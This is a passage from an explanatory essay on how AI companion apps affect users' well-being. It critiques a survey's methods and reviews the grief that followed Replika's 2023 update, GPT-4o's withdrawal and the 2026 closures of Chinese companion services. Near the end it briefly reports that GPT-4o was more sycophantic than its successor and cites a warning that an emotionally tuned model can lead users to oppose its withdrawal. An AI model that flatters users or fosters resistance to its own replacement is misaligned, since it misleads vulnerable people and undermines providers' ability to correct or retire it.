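People may therefore judge a chatbot by a different comparison level than they use for friends. They might be insulted if a friend forgot about their bad knee every week, but excuse Replika for forgetting because it is software. Dogruel and colleagues call these relationships "hybrid", meaning partly human-like and partly machine-like.

The interviews also help distinguish two kinds of inequality. One is inequality of giving, where the user receives much more than they give, which benefits the user. The other is inequality of power, where someone else has much more power over the relationship than the user does. Abboud and colleagues associate perceived inequality of power with lower well-being, while Dogruel's interviewees described inequality of giving, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

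The company is a greater difficulty for the theory. It controls much of what the user gets from the companion but barely depends on any one user, who might be one of a million subscribers. Thibaut and Kelley discuss a similar arrangement, the traditional psychology experiment, in which the experimenter controls the subject's rewards and the subject has no control in return. They used it as a contrast to social interaction. Companion users have a little more power than the experiment's subject because they can cancel, and a great many cancellations would hurt the company.

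Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a provider's power to change a companion differs in kind from an ordinary imbalance of power. A domineering husband is still in the marriage, so his wife can confront him and he has to live with what he does to it. A companion app involves a user, an AI and a provider, but only the user and the provider are agents, and the provider, which has more power, is outside the relationship. It can change millions of companions with one decision and has no particular relationship to lose.

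Lange compares the provider with parents who employ a nanny. The parents can set her duties or replace her, but they can't rewrite her temperament. A provider can rewrite a companion's temperament while the user's chat carries on as if with the same partner. Lange calls the result "displaced vulnerability", because the user opens up to the companion while an outside party controls what happens to that openness. This is a moral argument about what providers owe people, and it would hold even if users felt perfectly safe. But it also shows that a theory built on two-party relationships can leave out the provider.

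Some users also distinguish between their companion and the company that runs it. Many of those in the study by Djufril and colleagues blamed Replika's developers for the 2023 change and saw their companion as a fellow victim, which seems to have strengthened the bond. The abstract of the 2026 study refers to "relational power imbalance" without saying between whom. A user could feel equal to Mara but powerless against the company, or could feel that Mara herself has power over them. The article's questionnaire should show which of these the survey measured.

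According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas argues that the right framework is instead attachment theory, the psychology of bonds such as those between children and caregivers. This theory does not rely on exchange, so it could explain comfort and grief without assuming that the chatbot has any stake in the relationship. However, the review that Dolan reported found that existing studies do not show true psychological attachment to chatbots, and attachment to Mara would not by itself explain why it matters who controls her.

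The best defence of Interdependence Theory is that it may require only *perceived* interdependence. Rusbult's formula uses a person's own estimate of what a relationship offers, and she noted that the relationship's attributes may exist only in that person's perception. People can also be committed to things that cannot reciprocate, such as sport or the environment. A meta-analysis cited in *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults* included samples on both. Across all 202 samples, with 50,427 participants, satisfaction, alternatives and investments together explained 54% of the variation in commitment.

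Users of companion chatbots can perceive a two-sided relationship, which doesn't require the AI to have feelings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on these chatbots, attributes "perceived reciprocity" to responsive replies, a continuing history and the impression of someone on the other side. In a study described in AlphaGalileo's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones*, some people asked their AI partners for permission to take part.

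This defence works well for commitment and for the comfort people take in a warm companion, but less well for power. Thibaut and Kelley wanted to describe the objective pattern of interdependence first, so that they could tell when people had misunderstood it. A user who has never thought about the company is as exposed to its decisions as one who worries about them.

A warm, constantly available companion might also make users feel less vulnerable without making them any safer. If so, part of the benefit in the first chain would come from not noticing the risk in the second, and the anxious users might be better informed about that risk. Lange makes a related point about people who keep records of their chats, compare versions and look for other apps. Their behaviour may be a rational response to a relationship that somebody else can change, even though it can look like unhealthy dependence.

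## What a survey of 610 users can and cannot show

If company control leaves people feeling exposed, users who see more of it should on average report more vulnerability and lower well-being. A survey can test this prediction, but forum posts can't. Abboud and colleagues surveyed 610 people, and finding no such pattern would have been evidence against their explanation.

The 2026 study's abstract doesn't include the survey questions or the statistical method. Studies of this kind usually use a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that also allows for imprecise answers. Marriott and Pitardi used one in 2023, so their paper is a reasonable guide to how the newer survey may have worked.

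### From answers to scores

Researchers can't observe warmth directly, so they ask several questions about it and combine the answers. Marriott and Pitardi used five statements, including "I feel that my AI friend is warm". Suppose someone rates five such statements 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, for an average of 6. If the average for all respondents is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.25, this person's score is 0.8 standard deviations above average. Expressing every score this way lets researchers compare scales with different units.

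The questions on a scale should produce similar answers. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised answers depends on the number of questions, *k*, and their average correlation with one another, *r*:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Five questions with an average correlation of 0.6 give 3 / 3.4, or 0.88. Researchers generally want at least 0.7.

A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures what its name suggests. Of the nine scales in the 2023 survey, fear of judgment had the highest alpha, 0.953, even though its sample question didn't match what the interviewees had described. The sample statement for constant availability, "While chatting with my AI friend in the app, I receive information quickly", is about speed, and a fast app could still be offline at times.

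Researchers also drop questions that fit badly with the rest. Marriott and Pitardi dropped five, including one on warmth and two on sentience. In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 people about a human or chatbot partner. They removed a question labelled "Relationship–love" from their satisfaction scale because it was only weakly related to the other questions. Such cuts make a scale more consistent but can change what it measures. Without the question about love, this scale arguably measures a different kind of satisfaction with a partner.

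Overlap between scales is a bigger problem for a study of vulnerability. In an invented example, the company control scale includes "The company can change my companion at any time" and the vulnerability scale includes "I worry that my companion could change". People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other because the two statements express nearly the same thought. The survey would then find a strong link between company control and vulnerability, but much of it would come from the similar wording.

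The abstract of the 2026 study refers only to "well-being" and doesn't specify how it was measured. Marriott and Pitardi asked people whether they felt more confident after chatting to their AI friend, which required them to judge the app's effect for themselves. A question about satisfaction with life in general doesn't require that judgement, and people could easily answer the two differently.

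### Multiplying the links in a chain

In mediation, one factor affects another through a third. To measure this effect, researchers usually estimate each link in the chain, holding other factors in the model constant, and multiply the results. The table shows this calculation for the two chains that Abboud and colleagues propose. All the numbers are invented, and the effects are in standard deviations.

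| Chain | Calculation | Effect on well-being | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth → dependence → vulnerability → well-being | 0.5 × −0.3 × −0.4 | +0.06 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Emotional ability → power imbalance → vulnerability → well-being | 0.4 × 0.5 × −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| Both together | 0.06 − 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.05 to 0.01 |

In the first row, a companion that is one standard deviation warmer raises dependence by 0.5. That lowers vulnerability by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the fall in vulnerability raises well-being by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The two minus signs cancel, so the chain is good for the user. (The intervals assume that each link has a standard error of 0.04, roughly what 610 people would give, and that the errors are independent.)

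These effects are small, even though none of the links is especially weak. There can be strong statistical evidence for an effect through a long chain even if it makes little difference to anyone's life. For example, if well-being had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations would be about 0.07 points.

Suppose an update makes a companion one standard deviation warmer and one standard deviation more emotionally able. For example, it might start asking about the user's bad knee and saying how much it missed them. Well-being would fall by 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. A researcher who looked only at the overall change might report that the update had no effect, even though it had helped users through one chain and harmed them through the other.

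Statisticians call it inconsistent mediation when one cause increases an outcome through one path and decreases it through another. *How do core personality traits influence short video dependence*, a study of Chinese students, reports that the same traits were associated with more dependence on short videos through fear of missing out, and with less through confidence in one's own abilities.

Explaining an average near zero by opposing effects requires evidence for both effects. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health*, a study of older adults, found that the digital divide had no significant overall effect on mental health and attributed this to opposing paths. But the direct paths from digital access and use to depressive symptoms narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055 and 0.085), so the evidence for one side of the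 explanation is rather weak.

Opposite signs can also come from the statistical model. In *Sense of purpose and internet gaming disorder symptoms among college students*, students with a stronger sense of purpose had fewer symptoms overall, but once the model included self-control, purpose had a small link to more symptoms. The researchers warned against concluding that purpose makes gaming problems worse. They thought the remaining link might reflect how they measured things or factors they left out, such as students' motives for gaming. The same caution applies to two opposing chains in a survey of companion app users.

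Researchers usually use bootstrapping to estimate how precise a multiplied effect is. A computer draws 610 people at random from the 610 respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the product. It does this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results, sometimes with a correction for bias. If the range excludes zero, the researchers call the effect significant.

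*The effects of parental psychological control and career decision-making self-efficacy* used 5,000 bootstrap draws from 509 students. The estimated indirect effect of confidence about career decisions on anxiety about employment, through a form of motivation, was 0.129, with an interval from 0.068 to 0.203. The upper end is further from the estimate than the lower end, which is common for products and is one reason to prefer bootstrapping to a plus-or-minus formula. However, every draw comes from the same respondents and the same questions, so bootstrapping can't correct a biased sample or a badly worded scale.

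### The precision that 610 people can give

If the 610 people were a simple random sample of companion users, the survey would measure correlations fairly precisely. For example, a correlation of 0.30 between two scores would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.37. The standard method for calculating this interval, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical. On that scale, 0.30 becomes 0.310 and the standard error is 1 / √(610 − 3), or 0.041, so the interval runs from 0.230 to 0.389 before it is converted back.

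With 50 people, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. *The Imitation of Intimacy* compared 50 people with a partner nearby, 50 with a long-distance partner and 50 with a chatbot. Masterson and colleagues found no significant difference in relationship satisfaction between the groups and concluded that digital bonds can be about as satisfying as human ones. But an interval for the difference between two groups of 50 extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

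The survey of 610 people is much less open to that criticism. More respondents would not solve its bigger problems. Four times as many people would halve the width of a confidence interval, but if the estimate is biased, the narrower interval is more likely to exclude the true value.

### Who answers and who has already left

In a simple random sample, every companion user would have an equal chance of being chosen. Nobody has a list of all companion users, so researchers recruit from whatever group they can reach. The abstract doesn't report how Abboud and colleagues recruited their participants.

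Marriott and Pitardi described their 2023 recruitment through the Prolific panel as simple random sampling. Yet all 600 places filled within two hours, which suggests that the places went to whichever eligible panel members were online. About 60% of the final sample were men. The researchers could not compare people who took part with those who didn't, because Prolific did not supply the necessary information.

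To enter the chatbot group in *The Imitation of Intimacy*, people had to confirm that their relationship with the chatbot was intimate, so the group's high satisfaction is weak evidence about everyone who tries a companion. The researchers also acknowledged that having chosen these relationships may have affected how satisfied people were.

A more serious gap is that the survey leaves out people who quit. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app, and it makes 500 of them happier and 500 less happy. If 80% of the happier group and 20% of the less happy group are still using it a year later, a survey of current users will include 400 happier people and 100 less happy ones. The app will appear to have helped 80% of users, when the true figure is 50%.

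The bias could also run the other way. One of the people Marriott and Pitardi interviewed said that with support from real friends, or with therapy, the app "becomes redundant". If companions help some people through a difficult period and those people then delete the app, a survey of current users will miss some of the people it helped most.

Quitting can even create a link between two unrelated things. Suppose that warmth has no effect on well-being, but people with a cold companion keep it only if they have nobody else to talk to. Among the remaining users, those with cold companions will tend to be more isolated and have lower well-being. A survey would then show a correlation between warmth and well-being purely because of who stayed. This is a realistic worry because Interdependence Theory predicts that people with poor alternatives will put up with more.

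### One questionnaire, one mood

In most surveys of this kind, people answer all the questions in one sitting. Someone having a bad day may rate the companion as colder, the company behind it as more threatening and life as worse. Someone else may tick high numbers throughout. Both make the scores correlate for reasons unrelated to companions.

Marriott and Pitardi tested for this by looking for a single factor shared by all the answers. The factor accounted for 28.5% of the variation in one test and 30% in another. They found both results reassuring because the usual limit is 50%, but that limit is generous. In the second test, the factor had a loading of 0.55, meaning it had a correlation of 0.55 with the answers. Two questions with that loading will correlate at 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, even if nothing else connects them.

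Some of that shared factor was probably real, since people who feel close to a companion may find it warm and feel better for it. It can't have raised every correlation by 0.30, because some pairs of scales, such as loneliness and warmth (−0.03), hardly correlated. Still, much of a moderate correlation between two scales in one questionnaire could come from how people answer questionnaires.

Researchers can reduce the problem by taking one of the measurements from another source. Marriott and Pitardi suggested using data on how people actually use the app.

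### Which way the arrows point

The abstract uses causal verbs such as "create" and "increase", but it does not indicate that Abboud and colleagues randomly assigned people to different companions or surveyed them more than once. If they did neither, they assumed the direction of each causal link.

Suppose power imbalance and vulnerability correlate at 0.5, and vulnerability and well-being at −0.4. At least three different causal structures would produce the same correlation of −0.20 (0.5 × −0.4) between power imbalance and well-being.

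| Causal order | What it would mean for a user | Correlation between imbalance and well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Power imbalance → vulnerability → well-being | Noticing the company's power makes the user feel exposed and then unhappy | −0.20 |
| Well-being → vulnerability → power imbalance | An unhappy user feels exposed and then starts to worry about who is in charge | −0.20 |
| Vulnerability → power imbalance, and vulnerability → well-being | Feeling exposed makes the user both unhappy and alert to inequality | −0.20 |

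A good statistical fit can't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same data. Marriott and Pitardi's model fitted well by the usual measures, but they wrote that they had based the directions of its links on theory. Causation may also run both ways, as in the 12-month study covered in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, where loneliness and chatbot companionship each predicted the other.

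*Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs*, a commentary on psychedelic research, warns that mediation estimates from a single measurement can be highly biased, with no way to tell in which direction. Evidence from other fields suggests the problem is common. In *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain*, a systematic review, 27 of 34 mediation studies were cross-sectional, and several of the effects they supported did not appear consistently when researchers followed people over time.

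*Do intrapersonal factors mediate the association of social support with physical activity* followed young women in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and found mediation in the cross-sectional data, but none of it held up in the longitudinal analysis of the same dataset. The researchers didn't treat this as a simple refutation, because the women had changed little between measurements, and the measurements may have been too far apart to catch short-term changes.

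Following people over time therefore helps only if the rounds of questions are timed to suit the process being studied. *Are Competence Beliefs or Value Beliefs More Important for STEM Career Aspirations?* argues that properly testing even a chain of three factors takes at least three rounds, so that each cause can be measured before its effect. Abboud and colleagues propose chains of four factors.

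### Factors left out, and factors that should be

A third factor can make two things appear to affect each other, which is called confounding. *Cross‐Sectional Studies*, a review of research methods, gives the example of exercise and gum disease. Smoking may influence both, so people who exercise could have healthier gums even if exercise had no effect on gum health. Researchers try to remove this confounding by comparing people who smoke the same amount, or by including smoking in a statistical model.

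Similarly, a survey of companion chatbot users might find that people who feel closer to their chatbot are lonelier, but that this link disappears once the researchers account for social support, the help and company that people get from others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that intimacy with a chatbot correlates with social support at −0.4, and loneliness correlates with social support at −0.6. Even if intimacy has no effect on loneliness, the two will correlate at −0.4 × −0.6 = 0.24, because people with little support tend to be both lonelier and more intimate with the chatbot. Among people with equal support, intimacy and loneliness will not correlate.

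Such a result could mean that people who lack support are lonely and therefore grow close to chatbots. In that case, the chatbot did not cause the loneliness, and including support in the analysis removes a misleading link. But people who grow close to a chatbot might also neglect their friends, lose support and become lonely as a result. The loss of support would then be part of the harm, and including support in the analysis would hide the chatbot's effect. The same survey data would fit both explanations, so other evidence would be needed to choose between them.

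A person with few friends may depend on an AI companion more, feel more exposed to losing it and be less happy for reasons that have little to do with the app. The 2026 study's abstract doesn't mention social support. In 2023, Marriott and Pitardi found that age, gender and choice of app didn't change their results. They suggested that later research should consider how long people had used the app and what kind of relationship they had with the AI.

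Controlling for a factor that lies on the path from cause to effect blocks the effect that researchers want to measure, so including more factors isn't always better. The 2023 paper may have this problem. The table compares the simple correlations in that survey with the coefficients from the full model.

| Pair of scores in the 2023 survey | Simple correlation | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
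| Warmth and well-being gained from the app | 0.488 | 0.072 |
| Belief in sentience and well-being gained from the app | 0.486 | −0.002 |
| Warmth and addiction | 0.078 | −0.176 |

People with warmer companions reported clearly more well-being, but the link almost vanished in a model that also included relationship strength. Marriott and Pitardi concluded that only relationship strength drove well-being. But if warmth makes a relationship strong, it could matter a great deal and still have a coefficient near zero in that model.

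The figures for sentience make it more plausible that the abstract and Kuletskaya's radio column could both be right about the same data. In 2023, people who thought their AI had feelings reported more well-being, but this link disappeared in the full model. A table of simple correlations for the 2026 survey would show whether emotional abilities followed a similar pattern.

The last row is also a reason to read the 2023 finding that warmth goes with less addiction more carefully. In the simple comparison, users with warmer companions scored no lower on addiction. Warmth was linked to lower addiction only when comparing users who were alike on the other factors, including the strength of their relationship and their fear of judgment. Real companions rarely differ in warmth alone, and in that survey people who rated theirs as warm also tended to think it sentient (a correlation of 0.498).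 A developer who made a companion warmer might therefore change several of these things at once.

### What to check in the full article

Most of these doubts depend on details that a full article normally reports. In any survey of this kind, a reader should look for:

- how the researchers found people, who could take part and whether former users were eligible
- whether the sample matches the stated rules (*The Imitation of Intimacy* gives a limit of 18 months for the length of a relationship, yet the long-distance relationships in it had lasted almost 24 months on average)
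- the wording of every question, including those the researchers dropped, and any overlap between the scales
- whether "well-being" refers to life in general or to benefits that people credit to the app
- the simple correlations as well as the coefficients from the full model
- the size and interval of each multiplied effect, since a significant result may still be tiny
- which other factors the model included, especially social support, earlier mental health and time spent with the app, and why
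- whether the researchers tried the links in a different order or published their predictions before collecting data
- any random assignment or later round of questions, either of which would make causal claims easier to defend

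## Whether company changes to an app harm its users

A sudden update is closer to an experiment on company control than a survey is, because users don't choose when it arrives and their mood doesn't cause it. If they become distressed just afterwards, the update is a likely reason. Luka, Replika's maker, released the best-studied update of this kind in February 2023.

### Replika's 2023 update

Replika's subscribers could have sexual conversations with their companions through a feature called erotic role-play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, reported that a subscription cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and that about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. After Italy's data protection authority intervened over the risk to minors, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults outside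 Italy.

The company made the change without telling users. Companions that had flirted back the day before now answered "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long this would last. Many wrote that they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some people who had never paid for the feature also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

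On 24 March, seven weeks later, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to the old version, which included erotic role-play. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

### How attached the users were

De Freitas and colleagues ran five main studies. In the first, 101 members of Replika forums on Reddit rated their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their Replika. They scored each relationship for support and satisfaction, then chose which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed how close they felt. They rated Replika above all the others except the family member on all three measures.

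The paper's abstract says users feel closer to Replika than to "their best human friend", but the question was about a close friend, not necessarily their best. The respondents were also unusual. Most had a monthly subscription, and they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so the researchers suspected they were more reclusive than most people.

In the second study, 120 users imagined each of seven things ceasing to exist. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through the app's official Reddit and Discord channels. On a 100-point scale, the users rated how much they expected to mourn at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika also scored higher than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character.

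The researchers asked separately about disappointment. Users expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika or a favourite app, with both scoring about 75, but they expected to grieve more for Replika. These answers are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would feel.

### What changed on Reddit

The third study examined the real update. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to label their tone and main emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to about 141 a day afterwards.

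That sixfold rise overstates the change in mood, because people were also posting four times as much. The negative share of posts rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers checked whether this increase was seasonal or a normal reaction to any update. Averaged by day, the negative share rose by 11 percentage points around the February 2023 update. It fell by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, and by 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023. Something specific to the February update therefore seems to have upset people.

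Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts increased fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but remained small. Posts containing the word "refund" became far more common, rising from 3 to 321.

Software can mislabel posts, so two of the researchers read 100 that it had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing a Replika altogether. Posts labelled joyful had also increased, but mainly because of irony, nostalgia and tips for getting around the new filters.

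The study compared posts rather than following the same people, so someone who had quietly enjoyed the app for a year might have posted for the first time to complain. It is good evidence that the update distressed some users, but it can't show what proportion. De Freitas and colleagues say that this study alone cannot establish causation.

### The sense that a companion is someone else

They attribute the grief to *identity discontinuity*, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. The idea comes from philosophy and research on how people judge one another. People are more likely to think someone has become a different person after a change in morals or personality than after memory loss, and relatives of people with dementia show the same pattern.

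In the invented example of the night-shift worker, the companion, Mara, may still remember the worker's bad knee after the update. But on this account, the worker could feel that Mara has gone, because she now talks like a helpdesk.

The researchers tested the explanation in two experiments with users of various companion apps, recruited through Prolific. They randomly assigned each person to imagine one version of an update and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their original companion.

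| Experiment | Imagined update | Expected mourning |
|---|---|---|
| 320 users | Companion stays the same | 8 |
| 320 users | Companion stays the same, and users may return to the old version | 16 |
| 320 users | Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| 320 users | Companion turns cold, but users may return to the old version | 39 |
| 302 users | Companion stays the same | 14 |
| 302 users | Companion understands language better | 21 |
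| 302 users | Companion talks to 8,000 other users and loves 600 of them | 40 |

The people in the first experiment were less committed than the forum members. Only 23% had a subscription, and most saw their companion as a friend. Even so, imagining that their companion had turned cold raised expected mourning by about 42 points. An option to return to the old version reduced expected mourning by about 12 points, but it was still well above the level with no change.

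Participants in the second experiment considered both updates technical improvements, but they still expected to mourn, especially if the companion would also be in love with other people. Better language skills alone raised the score for identity discontinuity from 18 to 46. Developers therefore can't assume users will welcome an upgrade just because the product works better.

The researchers assigned the updates at random, so the differences in the table are causal, at least for imagined updates. The explanation for those differences is less certain, because people rated identity discontinuity and mourning on the same page. The link between those two ratings therefore has the same weakness as a link between two scores in the survey by Abboud and colleagues. The researchers had also predicted that the option to return would soften grief after users felt the loss, but they changed their model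 when the data suggested that the option made people less likely to feel a loss at all.

In one supplementary study, feeling that a companion's identity had changed led to more mourning among people who had invested more in the app, as measured by their subscription. This fits Rusbult's investment model. In another supplementary study, removing a companion's facial expressions disrupted its identity less than making it cold or ending erotic role-play did.

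### The latest version of the findings

A newer version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, added a second company, OpenAI. The team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, according to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a September article in the Harvard Gazette (Boles, 2026). They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, Replika's in February 2023 and OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025.

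The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

In both versions of the research, 38% of Replika posts were negative after the update. The later version gives 13% as the share before the update, but the earlier paper's daily averages imply 25%. The share therefore rose in both versions, by about 25 percentage points in the later one and 13 in the earlier one. A change in how the team selected or classified posts could explain the difference.

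The mental health percentages also aren't directly comparable with the 0.65% in the earlier paper, because they apply only to posts about loss, while the 0.65% applied to all posts. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures the words people use, not clinical assessments. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than the average person, and suspects that both their circumstances, such as having fewer offline friends, and the design of the apps contribute.

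OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and the reaction was milder than the one to Replika's unannounced change. The warning may not explain the difference, because people use ChatGPT for many things besides intimacy, so a milder reaction was likely anyway.

### Other companions that changed or disappeared

Posts about GPT-4o show that people can miss a chatbot for different reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called losing it "without prior notice" a huge blow to business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

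Lai concludes that taking away users' choice turned individual complaints into a protest about rights. The analysis matched words within posts, so it can show that these complaints occurred together but not that one caused the other. A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), counted about as many posts on how OpenAI responded and whether users could trust it (roughly 8,800) as on experiences with GPT-4o (8,548).

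OpenAI made GPT-4o available to paying users again within days. But according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company announced in early 2026 that developers would lose access to the model in February.

A broader withdrawal took place in China in July 2026. New national rules on chatbots that imitate human relationships took effect on 15 July, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed services on which people had created their own companions. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. ByteDance referred users to another of its apps, but Li said it was not the same.

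Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied 89 posts on the Chinese social network RedNote about the closures, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users copied their chat histories and character descriptions and loaded them into other apps. Some felt that their companion had come back. Others found that the new version invented shared memories or used the same loving words without the warmth, and one compared the move to losing a lover for a second time.

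Lai summarises an earlier study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks of people who lost the companion app Soulmate when it closed. Users described the loss as deletion, departure or death. Some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while those who felt that it was bound to the app grieved as they would for a permanent death.

Character.AI is the most recent case. Its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer of more than $32 million. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will go to the buyer, but those of users under 18 will not. A court must still approve the sale. The hearing is set for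 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over the privacy of children's chats. Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, so users could not find out who might soon control their companions until a judge made the company reveal the investment firm Octave Advisors.

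### Distress, fear and well-being

These cases strongly support the claim that changing or withdrawing a companion distresses some users. The evidence includes experiments as well as posts, and covers several products and two countries. Nobody has measured how common serious distress is among ordinary users, or how long it lasts.

There is less evidence that users fear such changes beforehand. The 120 people who imagined losing Replika said how they would feel if it happened, but not whether they expected or worried about it. Some posts do express fear. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, one person considering another app worried that it might also remove companions or change its model. But people who have just seen companions disappear have more reason to worry than most users.

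Abboud and colleagues also link awareness of the company's control to lower well-being. If this awareness causes the lower well-being, company control could harm even users whose companion never changes. None of the research on app updates tests this.

An accidental result in the first experiment comes closest to addressing this question. Among people who imagined that their companion stayed the same, an offer to return to the old version raised expected mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had changed something after all. Even a hint that a companion has changed may therefore unsettle users. However, the effect was small, and the study measured expected mourning rather than well-being.

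Past updates also make the survey by Abboud and colleagues harder to interpret. Some of the 610 respondents may have lived through Replika's 2023 change or a similar one. They would have learned how much control the company has and might still be unhappy about the change. The survey data would then show a link between company control and low well-being even if fear of future changes did no harm. Researchers could check by comparing people who had experienced an unwelcome update with people who hadn't.

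The sale of Character.AI is a cleaner test, because the app will soon have a new owner but the company has promised that the characters will stay. If knowing that a company controls the app lowers well-being, users who follow the news should feel worse than those who don't, even before anyone alters a character. A researcher would need to question the same people before and after they heard about the sale, since people who follow such news may differ from other users in other ways.

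### Changes that protect users

A change can upset people and still be good for them. Someone who quits smoking may feel worse for weeks, even though quitting improves their health. Likewise, a user's grief over a companion shows that it mattered to them, but not that it was doing them good.

Companies and governments have had serious reasons for some of these changes. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so it might be less likely to encourage a bad idea, although users missed the warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, the strength of the #keep4o protest was a reason for concern. China's new rules target content that manipulates users' feelings or could trigger extreme emotions in children. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press pointed to the psychological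 risks seen in the United States, including suicides among young people. Character.AI has settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

For a teenager in that position, even an abrupt end to the relationship could be better than letting it continue. But many of the people who lost companions in these cases were adults who showed no sign of being in danger. Chinese users called the closures "one-size-fits-all", and some said they would have accepted age checks or reasonable charges to keep their companions.

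A change is harmful in itself if it leaves people worse off in the long run, however carefully the company makes it. A change is badly handled if the company could have achieved the same purpose with less distress. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare similar changes made in different ways. The September 2026 findings cover only the first 30 days after each update, which is long enough to detect grief but not to show whether people later slept better, saw more of their friends or found another chatbot.

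Three companies in China closed similar services under the same rules but treated users differently, which came close to providing such a comparison. Yuan and colleagues compiled the arrangements in the table from notices and press reports.

| Service | Notice | Companions ended | Old chats afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Reported by 4 July | 15 July | Available until 15 October |
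| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Reported by 4 July | 10 or 15 July (reports differ) | No longer available |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Original date unknown | 30 June | No longer displayed |

Doubao seems the most considerate because it gave users three months to save their chats, though one user complained that it had no export option. If Doubao's users had coped much better than Qianwen's, that would suggest that how a company handles a closure matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues studied what users said and didn't measure how they coped, so their data can't show whether they did. They also caution that the rules may not have caused every closure. Other companion apps stayed open with new restrictions, such as blocks on minors and reminders after two hours of use.

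Luka seems to have handled the Replika update badly, whatever one thinks of erotic role-play. The concern was about minors, but Luka also removed the feature from paying adults without notice, so they found out when their companions rejected them. Luka restored the feature to existing users seven weeks later, which suggests it didn't need to remove it from all of them.

Handling changes better has limits, however. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, yet some ChatGPT users still felt that their chatbot was gone. An option to return to the old version reduced expected mourning in the experiment, but offering it would defeat the purpose of a change meant to protect those same users.

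Even hoping that a companion will return may harm users. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that people's reactions depend partly on how final the loss seems and whom they hold responsible. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, adds that people who think the loss is reversible can get stuck trying to restore the old personality. Some of the Chinese users were keeping their original accounts in case their companions came back. A company that doesn't intend to restore a companion would probably do better to say so.

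## Whether other research finds the same effects on well-being

Several teams have studied directly whether AI companions improve people's lives, either by giving people a chatbot and asking how they felt or by following users for months. They didn't measure company control or power imbalance, so their work can't confirm Abboud and colleagues' explanation, but it can show whether other methods also reveal both benefit and harm.

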